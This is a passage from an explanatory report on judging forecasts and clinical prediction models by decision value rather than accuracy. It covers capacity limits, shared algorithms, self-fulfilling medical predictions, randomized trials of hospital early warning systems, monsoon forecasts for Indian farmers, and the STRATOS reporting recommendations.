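| One conversation a day | just under 50% |
| 30% of suitable patients rule it out for non-clinical reasons | just under 75% |
| Each takes four days on average, and some patients go home first | 62.5% |
| Three a day, two days each on average, 10% ruled out | about 66% |
| The same, with outpatient staff reaching half of those missed | 76% |
| The same, with outpatient staff reaching all of those missed | 90.5% |

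The AUROC is 0.86 in every row. The simulation also showed that the hospital would do more good by spending its money on an outpatient service that reached half the missed patients than on one extra inpatient conversation a day, whatever capacity it started with.

The real losses from limited capacity could be larger. The simulated limit applied only to suitable patients, so unsuitable patients never took slots that suitable ones needed. All 5,000 days reuse the same 178 admissions, and Jung and colleagues chose the best threshold for each scenario in hindsight. Their spending estimates come from a trial in 2002 and 2003, and they acknowledge that savings are a poor stand-in for giving patients the care they want.

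*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) calls the net benefit that remains when resources are limited "realized net benefit" and gives formulas for it. One of its cases is an intensive care unit with only three free beds. To illustrate, suppose six patients have calibrated risks of 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 25%, and doctors would admit anyone above 20%. With enough beds, admitting all six would be worth 2.06 true positives on average. With three beds, admitting the three patients at highest risk would be worth 1.63, and admitting the first three to arrive would be worth only 1.03.

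Singh and colleagues also consider converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive does more harm because it takes a bed from surgery. If doctors therefore convert a bed only when the risk is at least one in three, the patient with a 40% risk gets one, and the total rises from 1.63 to 1.73.

Limited capacity can also change which model is best. The two frost forecasters who covered the same 100 nights can stand in for two models that assess 100 patients, 18 of whom need treatment. The doctors' threshold is 5%.

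| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Net benefit per 100 patients, no limit | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| Net benefit per 100 patients, 10 places | 3.7 | 8.9 |

Model A gives 45 patients the same 40% risk, so if ten of them get places at random, about four will need treatment. Model B picks out ten patients, nine of whom need treatment. Model A still has the higher AUROC, even though the task is to rank patients, because AUROC measures the whole ranking and only the top ten patients matter here.

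Hospitals can simulate more complicated limits with APLUS, a software library. Its *Tutorial (PAD)* uses three models that detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. About 35 patients visit the clinic each day, and in the example settings a specialist sees two patients a day on three days a week. Each week there are therefore six specialist appointments for about 245 clinic visits. A patient who can't get an appointment within 30 days goes untreated.

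Patients can also drop out before they reach the specialist's waiting list. In the example settings, a doctor reads 80% of the model's alerts and orders a test after 95% of those, and 80% of referrals lead to a follow-up. Even with a perfect model, only 61% of the patients who need a specialist would reach the waiting list.

The benefit of an appointment also varies with the severity of the disease. On a scale where healthy life counts as 1, treatment raises a patient with moderate disease from 0.85 to 0.90 and one with severe disease from 0.60 to 0.68. An appointment helps the severe patient 60% more, but ranking patients by their risk of having the disease won't necessarily put the severe cases first.

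APLUS reports each model's benefit as a share of the benefit it would achieve without any limits. The study protocol *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* includes a plan to run this kind of simulation for a connective tissue disorder before the team commits significant resources to using its model.

### Growers who share a forecast

In the cost–loss model, a grower's crop is worth the same amount whatever other growers do. This assumption is reasonable for a frost forecast that covers one valley, but it can fail when a forecast reaches most of the growers who supply a market, because their decisions together change the price.

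In *The Value of Better Weather Information to the Raisin Industry*, Lave (1963) studied California growers whose grapes could be damaged by rain while drying in September and October. With raisin prices held fixed, perfect rain forecasts were worth $90.95 an acre. But when Lave allowed prices to change, saving even modestly more raisins from the rain lowered the industry's total profits.

Babcock (1987), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Improved Climate Forecasting*, added growers who anticipate the change in price. In the paper's example, cotton farmers in the southern United States decide how much fertilizer to use before they know whether the next month will be wet or dry. Wet and dry months are equally likely, and fertilizer works better with more rain. The table compares average profit per acre under uninformative forecasts, which are right half the time, with profit under forecasts that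 are always right. Demand elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%.

| Demand elasticity | Forecasts right 50% of the time | Forecasts always right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $548.45 | $549.35 | +$0.90 |
| −2.0 | $532.50 | $532.81 | +$0.31 |
| −1.0 | $516.57 | $516.24 | −$0.33 |
| −0.7 | $502.98 | $502.07 | −$0.91 |
| −0.3 | $443.52 | $439.66 | −$3.86 |

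At an elasticity of −0.3, buyers want almost the same amount of cotton whatever it costs, so a large harvest sells at a very low price. With perfect forecasts, growers make $286 an acre in wet years and $593 in dry ones. They apply 170 pounds of fertilizer an acre when they expect a wet month and 159 when they expect a dry one, instead of 163 every year. This makes large harvests larger and small ones smaller, which lowers average profit.

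A grower would not do better by ignoring the forecast. One farm's harvest is too small to affect the price, so the grower would face the same prices with the wrong amount of fertilizer.

The cost gap would not reveal this harm. Babcock's growers predict the effect on prices correctly, so on average they earn what they expect. To find the harm, an analyst would have to add demand to the model and compare the whole industry's profits with and without the better forecasts. Even that comparison wouldn't show that the forecasts are bad for society, because it leaves out buyers. In a competitive market like this one, buyers should gain more from better information than growers lose.

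The losses are small, at most 0.9% of profit. The elasticities are hypothetical, and every grower in the example has the same weather. Babcock (1990), in *The Value of Weather Information in Market Equilibrium*, generalizes the result in a stylized model and finds that better forecasts can hurt growers even when they don't increase the expected harvest.

### Firms that share an algorithm

Companies can also lose by sharing a source of advice even when prices aren't involved. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own staff's ranking or an algorithm's. The algorithm is more accurate, but every firm that uses it gets the same ranking.

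An example with three candidates shows the problem. One candidate is outstanding and worth 1 to either firm, and the other two are worth 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan studied, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for a firm's staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm therefore puts the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for staff. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring that candidate.

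| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 44.2% when both rely on their own staff. If the algorithm wrongly ranks someone else first, the second firm to hire chooses from the same faulty ranking, whereas its own staff would assess the outstanding candidate independently.

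A firm that judged the algorithm by its own hires would correctly decide to keep using it. The loss appears only when someone adds up both firms' results and compares the total with what it would have been if neither had used the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in the Mallows model with two firms, however good the firms' staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. In a different model with three candidates, they give an example in which sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, they find a much smaller loss, with the value per firm falling from about 0.552 to 0.551.

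The effect isn't universal, since a sufficiently accurate algorithm improves the total even when everyone uses it. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that shared advice doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. These results are all theoretical. To measure the loss in a real market, researchers would need to know how often the firms' own assessments are wrong about the same candidates, since staff who share blind spots would also miss the people the algorithm overlooks.

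## Does the calculated value appear when people act on the forecast?

Value curves and decision curves usually show calculated value, which is what users would have gained, according to past records, by following the forecasts. Realized value is what people actually gain when they act on forecasts, and researchers have to observe them to measure it.

Past records can mislead because the outcomes reflect decisions people made without the forecast. A forecast of risk also doesn't show how much an action would reduce that risk. Neither problem matters much to a fruit grower, since lighting heaters doesn't change the weather and growers know what frost does to an unheated crop. In medicine, however, treatment can change the outcome that the model predicts.

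### Withholding treatment from the wrong patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical medical center that decides to reserve radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the center stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

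To put numbers on this, suppose the center has 200 patients and used to treat all of them.

| | Slow-growing tumor | Fast-growing tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Survive six months with radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Survive six months without it | 60 | 15 |
| Model's predicted chance of survival | 60% | 40% |
| Treated once the center uses the model | yes | no |

The model's predictions match the old records exactly. When the center acts on them, the number of patients who survive six months falls from 100 to 75. The AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.74, because the patients predicted to do worse now die even more often. Anyone monitoring the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

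Choosing by net benefit would also favor this model. If survival is the event and the center's threshold is 50%, treating a patient who survives does as much good as treating one who dies does harm. In the old records, treating everyone has a net benefit of (100 − 100)/200, or zero, while treating only the slow-growing tumors has (60 − 40)/200, or 0.10. After the change, the model looks even better, with a net benefit of 0.10 against −0.25 for treating everyone. The calculation counts the same benefit for every treated survivor, although radiotherapy did nothing for the patients with slow-growing tumors.

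The example is invented, but doctors do use forecasts this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to small cell lung cancer, where scores such as the Manchester score exist partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to fail. If the treatment would have helped them, their early deaths will seem to confirm the score.

### What monitoring can detect

A model that helps patients can seem to get worse. Suppose that, without a preventive drug, 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk group, and doctors give them a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer, at 15% and 10%. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this drop would no longer prevent those heart attacks.

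Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and before doctors had the model, they treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | benefit | harm |
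| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | harm | benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row and the heart attack example in the bottom one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1 after deployment. The table shows what can go wrong, but it is a poor substitute for measuring patients' outcomes, because real models use many features and doctors rarely treat everyone alike.

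Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. If 40% of a group survived before deployment and 40% still survive, then either the group's treatment didn't change or the change had no effect. Any model that affects outcomes must therefore lose some calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the patients with fast-growing tumors have a predicted survival of 40% and an actual survival of 15%. In the heart attack example, the high-risk group has a predicted risk of 30% and an actual risk of 15%. Both models have become miscalibrated, the first because its use led to more deaths and the second because its use prevented heart attacks.

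Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from American and European drug regulators focused on monitoring predictive performance. Looking at what happened to the patients whose treatment changed would have distinguished the two examples. A hospital comparing survival before and after the change in treatment would still have to rule out other changes made at the same time as explanations for any difference.

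### Predicting the outcome of each action

The proposed remedy is to predict what would happen to a patient under each available treatment. Such a model would give patients with fast-growing tumors a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 15% without it, and those with slow-growing tumors 60% either way. The center would then treat only the fast-growing tumors, and 100 patients would survive, as many as when it treated everyone, with half the radiotherapy.

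The center couldn't build this model from its own records because it had treated everyone. If some patients had gone untreated, the model would need to account for why. Suppose doctors had given radiotherapy to the 80 fittest patients with slow-growing tumors and not to the 20 frailest, and that 56 of the treated patients and 4 of the untreated patients survived. Survival would be 70% with treatment and 20% without, so a model could estimate a 50-percentage-point benefit even if radiotherapy had no effect.

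Researchers can avoid this error by using a large randomized trial, which assigns treatment at random, or records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival, but few hospitals have either. Researchers still need to test whether doctors make better decisions with a model built this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test. Such a trial gives the model to some randomly chosen groups of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other groups' patients.

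### Hospital warnings in randomized trials

Several hospitals have run trials of this kind with early warning systems, which estimate the risk that a patient will soon deteriorate. One system, CONCERN, infers how worried nurses are from the records they keep. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that CONCERN uses how often and when nurses assess a patient. The system then shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red icon, updated every hour.

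In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 37 hospital units to show the icon and 37 to continue as usual. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 36% lower in the units with the icon, with a plausible range of 22% to 47%. In those units, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others. NEJM Journal Watch converts this to one death avoided for every 250 patients.

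This is strong evidence, but the way the researchers counted deaths may have exaggerated the effect. They counted a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event, so someone who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care didn't count. Those transfers were 25% more common with CONCERN. Earlier transfers may be how the system saved lives, but they may also have removed some deaths from the count. The analysis also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any adverse event, and a warning could prompt a doctor to discuss such an order. These exclusions would explain the whole difference only if they left out about 130 additional deaths in the CONCERN units.

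*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system, a display of each patient's changing risk, on an 85-bed heart ward over 10,422 visits. Patients whose risk score spiked stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others, so the scores did contain information. But the display didn't detectably increase the time patients spent free of events such as cardiac arrest, emergency surgery and death.

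Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients into them. Keim-Malpass and colleagues acknowledge that this undermined the randomization, and it may have hidden a benefit. Neither this display nor CONCERN required a particular response from staff, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why only one trial found an improvement. The two systems used different data, and CONCERN ran in four hospitals instead of on one ward.

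Trials of mortality forecasts have also had mixed results. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomized trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which physicians received a warning when a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death. The trial met its primary outcome. In an earlier trial, REVEAL-HF, doctors saw heart failure patients' estimated risk of dying within a year. According to MDedge's *EHRs have no impact on inpatient heart failure clinical choices or outcomes* (2021), this changed neither the treatments they offered nor the patients' outcomes. Doctors who learn that such a patient is likely to die within a year may not know what to do differently.

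Doctors have a clearer response to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early antibiotics can save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies, but only three measured what happened to patients or their care. In a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. The alerts therefore changed what staff did, and a hospital has to establish that before it can credit an alert with saving lives.

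None of these trials allows a direct comparison between realized and calculated value. Rossetti and colleagues, for example, give CONCERN's earlier performance as an average accuracy above 97% and an AUROC of about 0.95. The researchers could not have predicted four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients from these figures without also knowing how often staff would act on a red icon and how much their actions would help.

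### Why the design of a study matters

Hospitals often report larger benefits from studies without randomization. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) compared 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals before and after introducing a warning system called the Epic Deterioration Index. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a 24% reduction in the odds of death. After adjustment for differences in the patients' risk, the reduction was 18%, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. About a quarter of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between the patients. Other improvements at the hospitals over the same period may have contributed to the rest.

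Comparing patients whose doctors responded to an alert with those whose doctors didn't is even less reliable. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* makes this comparison across 2,906 hospital admissions with an alert. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within a day and in 2.07% of the others. After adjustment, the risk was 46% lower for the reassessed or treated patients.

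An alert that doesn't help patients could produce the same result. Suppose half the alerts occur on well-staffed shifts, where staff respond to 80% of them and 1% of patients have a cardiac arrest. The other half occur on badly staffed shifts, where staff respond to 20% and 3% of patients have an arrest. The arrest rate would then be 1.4% among patients who got a response and 2.6% among those who didn't, also a 46% difference. Statistical adjustment removes such a bias only if the records include its cause. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, makes the same objection to a sepsis study that reported 18.7% fewer deaths among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours.

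When a trial isn't possible, one of the better options is a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the cut-off for an alert with those just below it. These patients have almost the same risk, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method. Among 9,938 patients at one hospital, the alert reduced the share who had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care or needed an emergency team by 10.4 percentage points. This measure counts a transfer to intensive care as a bad outcome, but in the CONCERN trial, transfers rose while deaths fell. Counting only transfers would have made CONCERN look harmful.

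### Accurate warnings about students

Wisconsin's public schools provide a longer record of what happens when accurate forecasts come without a clear response. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly a decade of these predictions and found that about 97% of students rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk.

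Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing students on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk category. They estimated that a high-risk label raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the plausible range ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so the label may have had no effect.

Schools may not have known what to do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state didn't prescribe how schools should act on them or systematically record what schools did. Without those records, nobody can tell whether schools ignored the warnings or tried things that didn't work. Results were similar in a federal trial elsewhere with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, where early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence in the first year but had no effect on the other outcomes studied.

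Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Wisconsin's dropouts are concentrated in a few places, with five schools accounting for 10% of them. Within a school, test scores and other individual facts added little to the prediction. The researchers argue that the state could have chosen students just as well using information about their schools and districts.

Suppose 1,000 students can have a mentor, and a mentor raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by five percentage points. Individual scores might pick students with an average 70% chance of graduating, and school-level information might pick students with an average 75% chance. The individual scores are more accurate, but both methods produce 50 extra graduates. This assumes, as Perdomo and colleagues do, that mentoring works equally well for everyone who isn't already very likely to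 graduate. If it worked only for students at the highest risk, individual scores would be worth having. Perdomo and colleagues also caution against applying their conclusion to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City.

### A monsoon forecast in 100 villages

Weather forecasts aren't self-fulfilling, because what a farmer plants doesn't affect when the rain arrives. The realized value of these forecasts still depends on what farmers believed beforehand and what they can change.

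Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested a forecast of the monsoon's arrival in the Indian state of Telangana in 2022. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered the forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to receive nothing. The study included about five households from each village. The forecast came about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change how much land they planted and which crops they chose. The researchers measured beliefs by asking each farmer to spread ten beans over the possible arrival periods.

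In villages that received the forecast, farmers' expectations of when the monsoon would arrive were 26% closer to the actual date than in villages without it. The forecast was for an average arrival date, so its effect depended on what farmers had expected. An early monsoon is usually better for crops, so the forecast was bad news for farmers who had expected one.

| What farmers had expected | Change in land planted | Change in spending on the crop |
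|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | −22% | −9% (uncertain) |
| An average monsoon | −3% (uncertain) | little change |
| A late monsoon | +21% | +31% |

These changes largely cancel out when averaged over all farmers. Researchers who looked only at the average amount of land planted could have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

Profits were harder to interpret because floods hit many of the villages in July. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that, among farmers who escaped the floods, farm profits fell by $341 for those who had expected an early monsoon and rose by $493 for those who had expected a late one, though both estimates are imprecise. Some of the farmers who planted less appear to have spent more time on other businesses, so the fall in farm profits doesn't mean the forecast harmed them. Food consumption per person, which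 reflects a household's income from all sources, rose by 7% across all the farmers offered the forecast. A broader index of welfare also rose slightly, and both results were only just statistically significant.

The trial covered a single season, and the forecast was right that season. It would have been right in 37 of 50 past years. In the other 13, farmers who trusted it would have prepared for the wrong season. If a wrong forecast does nearly three times as much harm as a right one does good, the average benefit disappears. The trial therefore shows what farmers can gain from a correct forecast, but the forecast's long-run value is probably lower. Burlig and colleagues don't report a value calculated from past seasons to compare with the trial's result.

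Other studies have found that farmers respond to forecasts. According to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), farmers in Pakistan who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticides when heavy rain was due, and farmers in Colombia who received forecasts and crop prices by text message cut their labor costs.

### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built these forecasts. They first asked what a farmer would believe without a forecast. In one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after June 26. But a farmer who has seen no monsoon rain by that date knows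 that it is late, and given that, the chance is 42%.

At longer lead times, the AI models alone didn't reliably beat what a farmer could infer from the calendar and the lack of rain, so the team combined two AI models with the statistical model of farmers' expectations. For forecasts one week ahead, the combination's Brier score was about 25% better than that of the historical record, but only about 15% better than that of the farmer's updated expectations.

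Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't judge such forecasts by one season's profits. Suppose a farmer's ordinary seeds earn $1,100 in a good season and $200 in a dry one, while drought-tolerant seeds earn $900 in both. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of a dry season, ordinary seeds earn $920 on average, but a farmer with no savings might sensibly choose the safer ones. A researcher who looked at a single season would find, four times out of five, that this choice had cost the farmer $200.

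One proposal is to measure whether farmers change their decisions, because a farmer who understands a forecast changes plans only if the new plan seems better. This needs a smaller sample than measuring yields, which vary for many reasons unrelated to the forecast. However, the test can't show whether a forecast is worth $5 or $500 to a farmer. It also fails if farmers misunderstand the forecast, because a farmer who takes a 60% chance of rain as a certainty will change plans too.

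The evidence so far from the 2025 program is weak even by this standard. In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31% to 52% of farmers reported adjusting their planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. Neither that account nor one in the Asia Insurance Post mentions a comparison group, which matters because farmers change their plans for many reasons. In the Telangana trial, 57% of farmers in villages without a forecast planted a different mix of crops from the year before.

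PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomized study in the state of Odisha that compared 1,007 farmers in areas that received the forecast by both voice call and text message with 1,051 in areas that received only texts. PxD, an organization that provides digital services to farmers, lists the study as completed but gives no results. Because both groups were sent the forecast, the study can measure the effect of adding voice calls but not the value of the forecast itself.

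### How people act on a probability

The calculated value assumes that people act whenever the probability passes their threshold. Forecasters have often worried that the public would misunderstand probabilities, especially when people should take precautions against an unlikely event.

Joslyn and LeClerc tested this in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). In three experiments, people played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads iced over. Some saw only the forecast low temperature. Others also saw how uncertain it was, or received advice on whether to salt.

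The temperature alone could mislead them. A forecast low of 1 °C suggests that the roads won't freeze, but even a 20% chance of ice would justify salting at the published cost–loss ratio of 0.125.

People who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall. They salted more often when it was worthwhile, held back more often when it wasn't, and trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, people who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act, and showing the uncertainty reduced this effect. These results support giving people probabilities, but the participants knew exactly what salting and icy roads would cost them, which few real users do. Aitken and colleagues note that how well people understand a probability also depends on its wording and context, and used focus groups with farmers to design their messages.

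### What people take from an AI's advice

When a person makes the final decision with advice from an AI, a disappointing result can mean that the advice added little or that the person used it badly. Guo, Hullman and colleagues separate these explanations in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They compare people's actual results with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They also calculate how well the ideal decision maker would do if forced to follow the AI only as often as people did.

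Suppose a doctor and an AI each make a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients. They agree on 70, and both are right on 60 of those. They disagree on the other 30. In 20 of these cases the scan is clear, and the AI is right 18 times. In the other 10, it is blurred, and the doctor is right 8 times.

| Who decides | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Ideal use of both: follow the AI only on clear scans | 86 |
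| Ideal use, but following the AI in only 15 of the 30 disagreements | 82 |
| Doctor who follows the AI in half of each kind of disagreement | 75 |

The doctor does better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The doctor makes 11 fewer correct diagnoses than with ideal use of the AI, four because the doctor follows it too rarely and seven because the doctor follows it in the wrong cases.

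These losses need different remedies. Showing the doctor the AI's record might encourage them to follow the AI more often, but a doctor who did so in every disagreement would get only 80 diagnoses right. To reach 86, the doctor has to recognize that the AI is unreliable on blurred scans.

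## Should decision value replace accuracy as the headline?

Developers advertise an AI tool by its headline figure, usually an accuracy score, and buyers use that figure to compare tools. Some researchers want a measure of decision value to come first instead. There are also good reasons to keep accuracy, mainly that forecasters often don't know how much harm their users' mistakes cause. The most detailed guidance recommends reporting both.

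### The argument for replacement

*Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a 2026 editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, comes close to asking for decision value to replace accuracy. It calls overall AUROC a misleading way to judge a medical model because, it says, AUROC treats every decision threshold as equally relevant. It favors choosing between models by average net benefit, or by a local version of AUROC, within the range of thresholds that doctors might use. AUROC doesn't strictly weight thresholds equally, but the objection holds because its actual weights have just as little to do with what patients need.

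The main reason to replace accuracy is that it can't show whether a hospital should use a tool. With net benefit, a hospital can at least reject a tool that is no better than treating everyone or no one. According to *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 review for cancer doctors, a model with a high AUROC but poor calibration and no net benefit isn't ready for clinical use.

But a good net benefit doesn't prove that a tool helps patients either. In the radiotherapy example, net benefit favored a model whose use cut the number of survivors from 100 to 75. A value curve drawn from old records can justify running a trial, but the trial is still needed to find out whether the tool helps patients.

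Cabitza and colleagues object mainly to making accuracy the headline figure, and they would still keep some of the older measures. They want researchers to check calibration near the thresholds that matter and to report accuracy at those thresholds.

### When nobody knows the costs

Decision value can be hard to calculate because a company may keep its costs secret, or patients may disagree about how bad a side effect is. An accuracy score seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't require that information.

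But the Brier score has assumptions about costs built in, because it averages over all cost–loss ratios. That average might suit someone who had no idea what their own ratio was, but even a grower who has never calculated theirs knows that losing the crop is much worse than wasting a night's heating.

That is often enough. To choose between frost forecasters A and B, who covered the same 100 nights, the grower only has to know which side of 0.26 their ratio is on. If they don't know, the choice is unresolved. B has the better Brier score, but choosing B for that reason means assuming which side of 0.26 the ratio is on.

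### One forecast for many users

The case for accuracy is much stronger when a forecast has thousands of users. A value curve covers users with different cost–loss ratios, but only for one event at one lead time. If a weather service's growers have ten different crop limits and want daily forecasts up to 15 days ahead, the service would need 150 curves for frost alone. Combining them into one number requires assumptions about how many users each curve represents and how much they stand to lose. Millard and colleagues give a similar warning about thresholds in medicine.

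A proper score such as the CRPS is a reasonable headline for a general forecast like this, provided the service also publishes value curves for its largest user groups. Medical models can have a similar problem when doctors use one risk estimate for more than a single yes-or-no choice. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for models that inform a continuum of decisions.

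Value is also harder to track over time. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients, and doctors use a threshold of 10%. When 10% of patients have the disease, the model's net benefit beats the best default by 70 true positives per 1,000 patients. If the prevalence rises to 20%, the advantage falls to 51, even though the model still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones equally well and its AUROC stays the same.

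Not every accuracy score is that stable. In the same example, the Brier score for always forecasting the base rate would rise from 0.09 to 0.16. Van Calster and colleagues advise against directly comparing models tested on different populations, whatever the measure. A developer can compare the value of an old and a new model as fairly as their accuracy by running both on the same cases at the same thresholds.

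### A flattering threshold

A developer who can choose the cost–loss ratio can choose the one that makes the product look best. Someone selling Finley's tornado forecasts could truthfully advertise that they deliver 52% of the value of perfect forecasts, without mentioning that the figure applies at a ratio of 1.8% and that users with a ratio of 50% would lose by following them.

Developers may also be tempted to pick a flattering accuracy score, since Finley's forecasts scored from 14% to 97% under four formulas. A buyer can remove most of the temptation by setting the range of thresholds before the test and asking for the whole curve within that range. Requiring the standard accuracy scores also helps, because a developer can't choose those to suit the product.

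### Whose losses count?

The person who picks the threshold may not be the one who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose an insurer decides which patients get a follow-up test that costs $500. If a patient needs treatment, the test saves the insurer $1,000 in later bills and gives the patient better health worth $9,000. The insurer's threshold is 50% if it counts only its own money, but 5% if it also counts the patient's health.

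The insurer can buy model A or model B, which behave like the two frost forecasters. Of the 100 patients they assess, 18 need treatment.

| | Model A, 5% threshold | Model B, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 45 | 10 |
| Patients needing treatment who get the test | 18 | 9 |
| Insurer's net saving | −$4,500 | $4,000 |
| Gain to patients | $162,000 | $81,000 |
| Total | $157,500 | $85,000 |

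An insurer that draws the value curve from its own accounts will buy model B, and half the patients who need treatment will go without the test. Judging the models by percentage correct wouldn't protect those patients, because B also scores higher on that measure.

A measure of value can serve the wrong person, but publishing the threshold at least lets patients see what the insurer assumed and object to it. Cabitza and colleagues argue that thresholds reflect values and have ethical implications, and they want researchers to state which trade-offs a model involves and how these affected its design. When the parties disagree, the developer can show the results at each party's threshold, though no formula can settle which party should prevail.

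### The STRATOS recommendations

The most detailed advice on what to report comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on statistical methods. *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, using two criteria:

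- The measure should be proper.
- The measure should either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the costs of errors. It shouldn't mix the two.

| Type of measure | Judged | Met both criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 1 (AUROC) |
| Calibration | 6 | 6 |
| Overall performance, such as the Brier score | 9 | 7 |
| Classification, such as percentage correct | 11 | 0 |
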